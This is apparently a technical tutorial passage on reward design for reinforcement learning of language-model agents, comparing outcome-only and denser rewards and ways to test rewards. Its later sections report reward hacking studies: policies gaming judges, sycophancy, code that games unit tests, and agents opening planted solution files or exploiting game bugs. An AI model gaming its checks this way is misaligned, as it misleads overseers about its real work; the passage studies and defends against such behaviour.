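Weights are harder to set when one of the terms comes from a learned reward model, because its scores may have no upper limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2026). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model predicts which responses people prefer. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO, the quality of its responses collapsed after the average score passed about 6, even though the score kept rising.

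They recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off:

R = sigmoid(r − r_ref) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

Here r is the response's score and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. A response with the same score as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. Raising the difference r − r_ref from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02, so the policy gets little extra reward for extreme scores. For a reward model trained on pairs of responses, the sigmoid gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer the new response to the reference.

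The table gives win rates against the starting model, in percent and adjusted for length, with another language model as the judge.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Clipped around a running mean | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Sigmoid of the difference | 70.8 | 69.4 |

The sigmoid kept the policy good for longer, which makes it less important exactly when training stops, but it did not produce a better model than the best checkpoint from unbounded training. Clipping failed, probably because its limits rise with average scores and so don't set a fixed ceiling.

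Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to PPO's second network, which predicts very large rewards poorly. GRPO has no such network, and in their GRPO runs the raw score caused no reward hacking and the sigmoid helped only slightly. GRPO's normalisation can also undo the sigmoid's flattening of high rewards. If four responses score 4, 4, 4 and 6 above the reference, their rewards are about 0.982, 0.982, 0.982 and 0.998, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the last one an advantage of 1.73.

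## Comparing with outcome-only training

A policy trained with carefully chosen auxiliary terms might have done just as well without them. To find out, a designer has to train a second policy on the outcome reward alone. Researchers who have done this disagree about which policy performs better, partly because they hold different factors constant in their comparisons.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

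Both runs should start from the same model, train on the same tasks, and make the same number of updates. They should also use the same algorithm, which is easy to overlook. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a text-based game with rewards at three densities, using PPO and RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others.

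| Steps per reward | Score with PPO | Score with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (completion only) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The model scored 0.29 before training, so giving a reward about every three steps did not improve its score with PPO. With RLOO, that frequency worked as well as any other.

The environment has to be equally reliable in both runs. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Explore More, Drift Less* that training levelled off near 47 percent before they stabilized the server running their tasks. Comparable recipes reached 73 to 74 percent afterwards, a larger change than most reward terms produce.

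Training with a process reward can use more compute per update than outcome-only training, because an LLM judge that scores every turn needs its own hardware and the process reward can make episodes longer. Comparing runs after the same number of updates measures how much the policy learns from each batch. To decide whether to use compute on a judge or on more attempts, a designer can compare runs at equal compute.

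When two methods score close together, the one that was tuned more can come out ahead for that reason alone. Suppose final scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, and an auxiliary term has no effect. A designer who tries five weights for the term and reports the best run will, on average, beat the average baseline run by about 2.3 points. The baseline should get as many tries, for instance with different group sizes.

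The evaluation should not use the scorer that supplied the auxiliary term, because the policy may have learned to produce whatever that scorer rates highly. Using a different scorer may not be enough. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, warn that training and evaluation signals can share assumptions about what counts as progress. For example, two judges from different companies might both wrongly give credit for frequent checking. An exact test of the final result, if one exists, avoids this problem.

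### The video-editing experiment

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, held most of these things equal. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to edit film trailers, using 716 tasks from 43 films for training and 81 tasks from six other films for validation. There were four kinds of task:

- Content Selection: choose the shots that belong in a described stretch of the trailer.
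- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order.
- Rough Cut: choose where each shot starts and ends.
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions to a finished sequence of pictures, then render the result.

The outcome reward ranged from 0 to 1. A program alone scored Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing, a program and an LLM judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored Rough Cut, and the judge alone scored Fine Cut.

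A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplied the process reward. It gave a turn +1 for relevant new information, a verified correction or a useful edit, 0 for routine work, and −1 for an error or needless repetition. The software averaged three such judgments per turn. The judge saw the agent's actions and the tools' responses but not its private reasoning. Each turn's advantage was:

A = A_outcome + λ·A_process

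The training code normalized each turn's process score against the scores for the same turn number in other attempts at the task. It normalized the outcome separately, so λ directly controlled the influence of the process reward. Zhao and colleagues compared a fixed λ of 0.5 with one that faded to zero. Each version trained for 50 updates, with 16 tasks per update and eight attempts per task.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall | Truncated episodes |
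|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Decayed process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the process reward led to better results than outcome-only training on Fine Cut and worse results on every other task. On Content Selection, the policy's score fell below its untrained level, to about what an agent would get by submitting every candidate shot (0.478).

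Truncation explains much of the damage. An episode is truncated when it runs out of turns or text, and an agent that hasn't delivered its file by then scores zero. The fixed-weight policy made 166 tool calls per episode, compared with 52 after outcome-only training. On Rough Cut, which has a limit of 100 turns, it took 85 turns instead of 38. It kept gathering evidence, which the judge rewarded turn by turn, and often never submitted an edit. The process reward kept rising during training, while the outcome reward fell after update 30.

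The faded version kept λ at 0.5 through update 20 and then reduced it along a cubic curve, where u is the update number:

λ = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³ for updates 20 to 30, and 0 afterwards

λ drops quickly, from about 0.36 at update 21 to 0.06 at update 25. The last 20 updates used only the outcome reward, and the policy relearned to finish most of its work.

Nearly 90 percent of the faded version's overall lead over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut, where it scored 45 percent higher. Zhao and colleagues suggest that scoring each turn separately adds more on Fine Cut because its episodes mix good and bad turns more evenly, and a single score rewards or punishes all the turns in an episode together. When the process judge labelled the untrained model's turns, it rated 17 percent of Fine Cut turns good and 36 percent bad, compared with 43 to 55 percent good and 9 to 12 percent bad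 on the other tasks.

The scoring may instead explain the gain on Fine Cut, the only task that an LLM judge scored entirely. Both judges are Gemini models, so they may share preferences. Rough Cut counts against this explanation because the process reward brought no gain there, even though the judge supplied 60 percent of the score. Narrative Sequencing also improved, and a program computed its entire score.

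The larger weakness is that Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, with the same random seed. They evaluated every task four times, which shows how much a trained policy's answers vary but not how much the results would vary between training runs. The overall lead of 0.034 could therefore partly be luck. The Fine Cut lead of 0.092 is more convincing, though it comes from 26 tasks.

The faded version also had an advantage in tuning. The researchers chose its fading window after seeing the fixed-weight run's training curves, and started it from that run's checkpoint at update 20. They did not give outcome-only training a comparable second attempt. The faded version also used more compute, because the judge read episodes in segments of ten turns. With 128 episodes of 45 turns and three judgments per segment, one update required 1,920 judge calls.

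Zhao and colleagues also tried a denser signal without any reward. They trained the policy to match, token by token, the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that had extra information. When the copy was given the reference answers, the overall score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's. When it was given suggestions for each turn, the score was only 0.044, so more frequent feedback is not enough by itself.

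### Outcome rewards with more exploration

Pu and colleagues argue that outcome-only training looks weak because researchers usually run it badly. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to do everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. The reward was 1 if the final state passed every test and 0 otherwise. In February 2026 the trained model topped the AppWorld leaderboard, scoring 86.9 percent on the standard test set and 67.6 percent on a harder one that includes apps absent from training. Some systems built around larger commercial models have reported higher scores.

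Their recipe addresses two problems. The familiar one is that groups in which every attempt fails provide no signal. To reach a share τ of useful groups on tasks that the policy solves with probability p, a designer needs a group size of roughly:

n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

If the policy succeeds on 5 percent of attempts, a group needs 32 attempts to have an 80 percent chance of containing at least one success. The researchers used groups of that size. Only 34 percent of groups of eight would contain a success. They also kept the hardest tasks, which other researchers had dropped as harmful. These tasks kept providing signal after the policy had mastered the easier ones.

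The other problem is drift. There were only 90 training tasks and each one came up 90 times, so the policy could settle into a narrow set of habits. Pu and colleagues made one update per batch, so that no update used attempts from an older policy, and added a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. They also gave every token the agent wrote equal weight in the loss. Averaging within each episode first would have given less weight to each token in a long episode, including the tokens where the agent recovers from mistakes.

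The table shows the effect of changing one part of the recipe at a time, using the training limit of 50 turns. Raising the limit to 100 turns at test time increased the full recipe's average to 83.2 percent, compared with 32.4 percent for the untrained model.

| Version | Standard test set |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 79.5% |
| Reward for the share of tests passed | 77.7% |
| Loss averaged within each episode first | 74.1% |
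| Without the hardest tasks | 73.5% |
| Without the drift penalty | 72.5% |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1% |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% |

Partial credit for passing some of the tests made little difference. Each version had a single training run, and Pu and colleagues regard the 1.8-point loss with partial credit as only suggestive. The partial-credit version also used settings chosen for the sparse reward. The result shows that partial credit was unnecessary in this setting, but not that it was harmful.

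The experiments don't establish the larger claim that dense rewards merely compensate for too little exploration. They tested partial credit with groups of 32 and the sparse reward with groups of eight, but never partial credit with groups of eight. A score well above 63.1 percent in that missing test would have shown that partial credit can replace exploration. Groups of eight also gave the policy a quarter as many attempts in total, so part of the 16-point loss may come from less data.

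The recipe also worked for software repair, where it raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 31.3 to 47.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs with tests. The reward there added a small auxiliary penalty to the outcome reward. An agent that crashed, ran out of time or produced no usable patch got −0.2, while one whose patch failed the tests got 0. The penalty encodes the belief that a testable patch is better than none, and when all attempts fail, it is the only part of the reward that ranks them.

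Exploration on this scale takes a lot of compute. The AppWorld run used 259,200 episodes and about 2,690 GPU-hours. It depended on programs that could check every result, so it doesn't show that training on outcomes alone is enough for open-ended research or other tasks that programs can't check.

### Evidence for denser rewards

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained several kinds of agents and compared outcome rewards alone with outcome rewards plus step scores. An LLM judge read each action and what happened next, such as a tool's output or a change on the screen. The combined reward for a step was the outcome plus the average of the judge's votes on it. The training code then compared actions with the same step number across attempts.

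A 4-billion-parameter agent that solved mathematics problems with tools scored 0.25 after 250 updates with the combined reward and 0.19 with the outcome reward alone. The evaluation used the 30 problems of AIME 2024, so the gain is about two problems. A program can check the answers, so the judge's preferences could not inflate the result. An agent that operated a computer through its screen scored 0.33 with the combined reward and 0.31 with the outcome reward after 120 updates. That evaluation used the training tasks, so it doesn't measure performance on new ones. Hosting the judge also took extra hardware, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

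Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, tested whether the best density depends on model size. Their agents planned trips in TravelPlanner, a benchmark where an itinerary must obey rules of common sense and the user's own constraints, such as a budget. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 1,198 successful examples, then trained them with four rewards:

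- Dense: credit for the share of rules met, for meeting every rule of one kind, and for complete success.
- Medium: the same without credit for the share of rules met.
- Sparse: credit for complete success only.
- Staged: dense for two passes through the data, medium for two and sparse for the last.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test trips that met every rule.

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Dense | Medium | Sparse | Staged |
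|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 3 billion | 12.2 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| 7 billion | 19.7 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 57.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from staging, that the largest does best with the dense reward, and that a sparse reward alone is never the best choice. Their results only partly support this. With 1,000 trips, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. The sparse reward came within 1.1 points of the best at 1.5 billion parameters and within 1.9 at 7 billion. The clearest difference is that the largest model did 5.8 points worse with staging than with the dense reward.

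For the smallest model, replacing plain GRPO with DAPO under the medium-density reward raised success from 30.1 to 36.9 percent, a larger gain than any change in reward density produced. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal.

The dense reward also hurt performance outside travel planning. On seven sets of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 41.9 percent before reinforcement learning to 36.7 percent after training with the dense reward. With the medium reward, the average rose slightly, to 42.9 percent. Density alone can't explain the drop, because the sparse reward also lowered the average, to 38.7 percent.

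### Which conditions favour each side

The experiments allowed very different amounts of exploration. The total attempts below are the number of tasks multiplied by attempts per task and by updates. The last two columns use each study's main score.

| Study | Added term | Group size | Attempts in training | Outcome only | With the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Judge's turn scores, faded out | 8 | 6,400 | 0.413 | 0.447 |
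| Wang and colleagues, screen | Judge's step scores | 8 | 7,680 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Wu and colleagues, 7 billion | Credit for rules met | 8 | about 40,000 | 0.609 | 0.628 |
| Wang and colleagues, tools | Judge's step scores | 8 | 64,000 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Pu and colleagues | Share of tests passed | 32 | 259,200 | 0.795 | 0.777 |

Every gain from an added reward term came in training with groups of eight attempts, the size at which Pu and colleagues found outcome-only training much weaker. With larger groups, outcome-only training might have closed some of these gaps. Larger groups would probably help least in video editing, where the outcome reward is a graded score and attempts rarely get the same score.

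**Episode length.** Intermediate rewards can help more in longer episodes, but length isn't the only factor. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) trained search agents with a reward for how much each turn improved the answer's overlap with a reference answer. Removing this reward lowered scores by about 4 percent on questions that needed one search step and 15 percent on those that needed several. *OpenClaw-RL* classes its tool-using agent's episodes as medium-length and its screen agent's as long, yet the tool-using agent gained more from intermediate rewards.

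In long episodes, which turns get the credit also matters. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated customer service, where an agent might have to look up a customer, an order and a product before exchanging an item. Every version was trained on the same batch of attempts, which made the comparison unusually strict. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.522 on a measure of how well the final database met the task's requirements.

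| Reward and how the training code spread it | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Success or failure, over all turns | 0.484 |
| Partial credit, over all turns | 0.563 |
| Partial credit, only on turns that showed progress | 0.510 |
| Partial credit, on random turns | 0.513 |

Partial credit for the result helped, but concentrating it on the turns that showed progress removed the benefit. In 98 percent of attempts the database changed in only one turn at the end, while success took five to eight tool calls. Concentrating the credit therefore left out the lookups that made the final change possible. When Zhou and colleagues repeated this part of the comparison on another benchmark with a model from a different family, concentrating the credit lowered success by 4.8 percentage points over 32 seeds. The method covers only the first round of training, because after that each policy collects its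 own data. The poor result for the success-or-failure reward may therefore not last in a longer run.

**Starting success rate.** Outcome-only training works best when the policy already succeeds fairly often. The AppWorld model solved 22.8 percent of the standard test tasks before training, and within about ten updates, no group of attempts failed entirely. The travel-planning models started at or near zero. Fine-tuning on demonstrations raised their success rates to between 7 and 20 percent, which a dense reward would otherwise have had to do, and the sparse reward was then competitive.

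An added reward term may not help even when a model's completion rate is very low. In the customer-service tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model completed the necessary lookups in only 24 percent of attempts, compared with about 70 percent for the larger model. None of the methods of assigning credit made a clear difference for the smaller model.

Part of the apparent effect of model size probably comes from differences in how often the models succeed before training. If every trip were equally hard, all eight attempts would fail in 56 percent of groups for the smallest travel-planning model and 17 percent for the largest. A small model that already does the task well may therefore not need staged rewards. Wu and colleagues tested no models above 7 billion parameters, so their pattern may not extend to frontier models.

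**Quality of the scorer.** The travel-planning and AppWorld terms count requirements that are part of success, so a policy that earns full partial credit has also completed the task. The video-editing judge rewarded activity that a policy could continue without producing anything. Even accurate scores can waste the training signal. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) reports 68 percent success with a sparse reward and 54 percent with a simple dense one. It attributes part of the gap to turns that read information, which received 26.5 percent of the gradient although they did not distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

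**Length of training.** An imperfect reward term can beat outcome-only training early in a run but fall behind later. *RSPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter shopping agent on dense rewards alone, and its success rate rose and then fell while the dense reward kept climbing. The learned step scores in PURE, described earlier, also failed only after hundreds of updates. A comparison that stops early can therefore favour a term that would fail in a longer run, so researchers should report the whole training curve as well as the final score.

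### When to fade a term out

A designer should fade out a reward term that exists only to help the policy learn the outcome. A term that rewards a quality people value in itself, such as DeepSeek's language term, should stay. A penalty for a shortcut should also stay as long as the checker accepts the shortcut, because the policy could relearn it once the penalty is gone.

Fixed schedules are hard to get right in advance. In the video-editing run, λ had to fall before update 30, which the researchers knew only because the fixed-weight run had failed. Fading too early can also hurt performance. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) compared schedules for a reward on reasoning quality in question answering. A linear decline did worst, averaging 2.35 points below the chosen schedule, apparently because the extra guidance disappeared too soon. A constant weight was stable but not the best.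 For the 7-billion-parameter travel planner, the staged schedule did worse than keeping the dense reward throughout.

A measured signal is safer than a date, and the right one depends on why the designer added the term. If the term ranks failures, its weight can follow the share of groups in which every attempt fails, f:

λ = λ₀ × f

With λ₀ at 0.5, the weight λ is 0.46 when 92 percent of groups fail completely and 0.05 when 10 percent do. None of these experiments tested this rule, but it phases out the term as the outcome reward provides more of the training signal. The code must normalize the term separately before multiplying it by λ, so that GRPO's normalization doesn't cancel λ.

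If the term assigns credit within long episodes, failed groups provide little information. A more useful check is to compare the outcome on held-out tasks with the term's own score. If the score keeps rising over two or three evaluations and the outcome does not, the policy is probably learning to raise the score without getting better at the task. In the video-editing run, longer episodes and more truncations would have supported this diagnosis. The designer can then return to a checkpoint from before the score and outcome diverged and start fading out the term there, as Zhao and colleagues did.

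When the curves are too noisy to read, the designer can branch the run by training two copies of one checkpoint for the same number of updates, one with the term and one without, and continuing the copy with the better held-out outcome. This doubles the compute for those updates but gives a fair comparison when the designer decides whether to keep the term. The final score should come from tasks that were not used to choose the branch. Wu and colleagues, for example, chose checkpoints on 180 validation trips and reported results on 1,000 others.

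## Testing the reward before and during training

Comparing the reward with outcome-only training takes at least two full runs. Tests that use less compute can reveal a faulty reward before the first update, or early enough in a run to return to a good checkpoint.

### Scoring a small set of responses

The designer picks a few representative tasks and collects about a dozen responses to each. The set should include good responses that take different routes, honest attempts that fail, and responses written to earn reward without doing the work. Someone who hasn't seen the rewards ranks the responses, a program computes each response's total reward, and the designer examines every pair where the ranking and the rewards disagree.

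Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made this comparison one of eight sanity checks and applied it to published reward functions for self-driving cars. A car that stays parked is clearly better than one that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions for which they could compute the total reward in both cases, seven scored the crash higher.

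For language models, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, supply good test material. They had a language model write reward terms for training on GSM8K word problems. Their answer score and two of the generated terms make a plausible three-term reward:

- Answer: 3 if the answer is right, −1.5 if it is wrong.
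- No leak: −1 if the correct answer appears in the reasoning section, 1 if not. This is meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning.
- Length: 3 if the reasoning has 100 to 400 characters, −1 if not.

The table applies it to five invented responses.

| Response | Person's rank | Answer | No leak | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, full working in 600 characters | 1= | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
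| Right, compact working in 250 characters | 1= | 3 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Right, 250 characters that stop before the result | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong, one slip in 600 characters of working | 4 | −1.5 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, 250 characters of filler and a guess | 5 | −1.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

The guess scores higher than the full correct solution, and the response that hides its result scores highest. The two added terms have a combined range of 6, more than the 4.5-point gap between a right and a wrong answer, so the reward violates the weight bound given earlier.

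Ahmadi and colleagues trained with the no-leak term and the length term separately, each alongside the answer score and two format terms. Accuracy was 5.5 percent with the no-leak term and 9.4 percent with the length term, compared with 43.8 percent with neither. In the no-leak run, the model learned to keep the correct number out of its reasoning and then guessed. With either term alone, these right answers still receive a higher reward than the wrong ones, so the test set must also compare right answers with one another.

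Another generated term could have passed the whole test. It gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and fewer for a correct answer with longer reasoning. Accuracy fell to 3.0 percent because the model wrote almost no reasoning and then gave an arbitrary number. Ahmadi and colleagues blame penalties that ignore correctness, but this term, as they describe it, rewards only correct answers. Designers can't predict from a ranking how a policy will change, so they should follow it with a short trial run. In Ahmadi and colleagues' work, this took 500 steps and 40 to 50 minutes on one GPU, and exposed all three failures.

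The same set of responses can reveal missing and duplicated qualities. If a person clearly prefers one of two responses with equal scores, the reward omits something. If two terms rise and fall together across the set, they may be counting the same quality twice. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) provides a numerical version of the ranking test, which measures how well the preferences implied by a reward match a person's. The paper cautions that this measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

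### Totals, risk and trial and error

Designers should compare total rewards over whole episodes because training maximizes those totals. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent had to spend as much time as possible fed, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. In 53 percent of cases, the policy that maximized the expert's reward was not the intended one. Experts tended to score how good each situation was without working out what the scores would add up to. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty gives the same reward as being fed, the agent maximizes its total by staying at the water and drinking.

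A reward also sets how much risk the policy should take. Suppose B is a safe outcome, and the alternative is a gamble between a success C and a failure A. The reward is indifferent when the chance of success is p, where G is the total reward:

G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A)

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.2, the policy should guess whenever it is more than 20 percent sure. A designer who wants it to answer only when it is more than 80 percent sure would have to lower the reward for a wrong answer to −3. Knox and colleagues checked nine driving rewards this way, including one for a racing game. None required safer driving than they estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

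A designer who finds a flaw will usually adjust the reward and try again. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Trial and error can overfit the reward to one training setup, and 68 percent of the experts in the grid-world study overfit theirs this way. Booth and colleagues also ranked thousands of rewards by the results they produced, and found that changing the learning rate, discount factor or algorithm gave a largely unrelated ranking. The effect may be weaker in language models, but a change of algorithm is a good reason to repeat the trial runs. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning shaping terms that the designer defines separately from the true reward. They would change the true reward only when a run changes the designer's understanding of the task.

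### Searching for exploits

People who test a reward by writing responses that game it will miss the exploits they don't think of. An easy way to find more is to sample a thousand responses from the starting policy and read the 20 with the highest reward. This finds only exploits the policy already produces, so a more thorough method is to train a model to game the reward.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for learned reward models. It trains two models against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker is a language model rewarded for high scores and for escaping detection. The Auditor is a classifier that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that a response is genuine.

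The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. The researchers select likely exploits with a score:

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the Hacker's score minus the score of the response people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. C measures how closely the Hacker's response and the preferred response match in the direction they differ from the rejected one, within the reward model's internal activity. If the preferred response scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 4, then G is 2. S is then 1.8 if C is 0.1, which makes the response a likely exploit, but only 0.2 if C is 0.9.

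After this contest, the Auditor limits the reward in ordinary training by multiplying the original score by A^γ, where A is the estimated probability that the response is genuine. When γ is 2, a response keeps 79 percent of its reward if A is 0.89 and 4 percent if A is 0.21. The scores must be positive for this to work, since multiplying a negative score by 0.04 would raise it. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

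| Measure | Before RL | Reward model alone | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code that games the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code that passes held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. The Auditor nearly removed the increases in sycophancy and length, but gaming in code remained almost five times as common as before training. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length also transferred poorly to code. The method needs access to a learned reward model's internal activity, so it can't check a unit test or a judge available only through an online service. For those, a designer can train a small throwaway policy on the reward and read what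 it learns to write.

### Planting exploits and counting their use

When researchers look for cheating in transcripts, they depend on a person or an LLM judge to recognize it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this by planting the shortcuts themselves. They wrapped 21 text games in a simulated file system and hid four kinds of shortcut in it: a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, a readable copy of the opponent's instructions, and a file that changes what the opponent sees. The software records exactly which shortcuts the model used.

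On average, twelve models exploited the bugs in 34.8 percent of trajectories, the solution files in 12.7 percent, and the opponent's instructions in 17.5 percent. Models that rarely used one shortcut sometimes used another often. GPT-5.4-mini never used three of the four shortcuts but exploited bugs 40 percent of the time. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. In a series of Wordle games, models that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

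The same approach works for realistic coding tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the tests to 89 command-line tasks. File watchers logged any access to the folder. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent opened or changed those files, grouped by what was added to its instructions.

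| Model | Nothing | Warning against hacks | Warning about a leak | "Do not access" solutions or tests | "Don't read" the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

Precise prohibitions worked far better than the general warning for all five models, but a designer can give only a general warning about an unknown flaw. The counts exclude any exploit that the researchers did not plant. They can also overstate bad intent in the first column, because the folder's readme describes the contents but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them.

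A designer can run checkpoints through such tasks to see whether the reward is making cheating more common. Neither paper tested this use, and Roth and colleagues leave it to future work. The planted tasks should stay out of training, because a copied solution would earn the outcome reward and reinforce cheating. Adding a penalty for opening the file could teach the policy to avoid only that file, as with the monitors described earlier.

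### What to watch during training

The training code should log every term separately, because the total can rise while the outcome score falls. Suppose the outcome score falls from 0.50 to 0.45 while an auxiliary score with a weight of 0.5 rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The total then rises from 0.70 to 0.85. In the video-editing run, the process score also rose while the outcome score fell. The logs should also include each term's spread within groups, since GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group.

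The two curves separate sooner on some tasks than on others. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, sycophancy caused a decline only after long training. With length bias, true performance peaked early and then fell. In coding, performance dropped abruptly below its starting level once the policy learned to exploit the tests. A designer who evaluates only occasionally could miss the whole transition.

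Length and repetition should each be plotted separately for correct and wrong responses. Longer responses are not always padded. In the experiments by Ahmadi and colleagues, the best reward term gave 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, whatever they contained. The trained model averaged 6.5 lines in correct responses and 5.5 in wrong ones, and a larger share of the lines in correct responses contained arithmetic. This is evidence against simple padding, but a comparison with a model trained without the term would be more informative, because the term could have added useless lines to both correct and wrong responses.

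Another warning sign is that the reward stops agreeing with a scorer that isn't used in training. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits that all had high scores from the reward model. The reward model averaged 0.91 on the genuine responses and 0.89 on the exploits, so its score barely separated them. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The designer can use such disagreement to choose which responses to read first, and the highest-scoring ones deserve particular attention. In another sample, 303 of the coding responses that scored above 0.85 were exploits and two were genuine.

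### How well models detect hacks

Developers can ask language models to look for hacks. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this on 517 coding conversations. Of these, 249 contained no hacks, and the rest contained hacks of 54 kinds. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, and software engineers checked them.

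The best model at detecting reward hacks, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45 percent when it judged one conversation at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. Macro F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the two classes, so it is not the share of hacks caught. Random labelling of an even mix would score about 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm when judging single conversations, but it missed most of the hacks. Models often excused a hack because the user had accepted the work or the agent had disclosed its shortcut. All the models date from January 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

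Comparing conversations helped most when few of them contained hacks. As a hack spreads during training, most responses to a prompt may soon use it, so a monitor that compares only current responses could get worse just when the designer needs it. Adding honest responses from earlier checkpoints to the comparison should help, though Deshpande and colleagues did not test this.

### Removing one term at a time

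After training, the designer can measure each term's contribution by training again without it. A reward with three auxiliary terms needs five versions: the full reward, three with one term missing, and the outcome reward alone. The outcome-only version is necessary because terms can overlap. If two terms both discourage padding, removing either one may lower accuracy by one point, while removing both lowers it by ten.

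Small differences in accuracy between versions of a reward may come from chance. Ahmadi and colleagues trained one combination of reward terms with three random seeds and got accuracies of 66.0, 65.2 and 62.7 percent, a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. With three runs of each version, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of one or two points would be weak evidence that one version is better.

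The way a program reads the answers can also distort the comparison. A combination of three generated terms scored 58.5 percent, while the best combination of five scored 66.0 percent. When the researchers also accepted correct numbers outside the required tags, the scores rose to 67.7 and 67.3 percent, respectively. The five-term combination had apparently produced better formatting than the three-term one, but not better mathematics.

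A useless reward term can look necessary if the designer tuned all the weights with it present, because removing it leaves the other weights badly adjusted. The reduced reward therefore needs its own tuning, as the outcome-only baseline does. Booth and colleagues give the same warning about removing parts of a learning algorithm.

### Reconstructing what training rewarded

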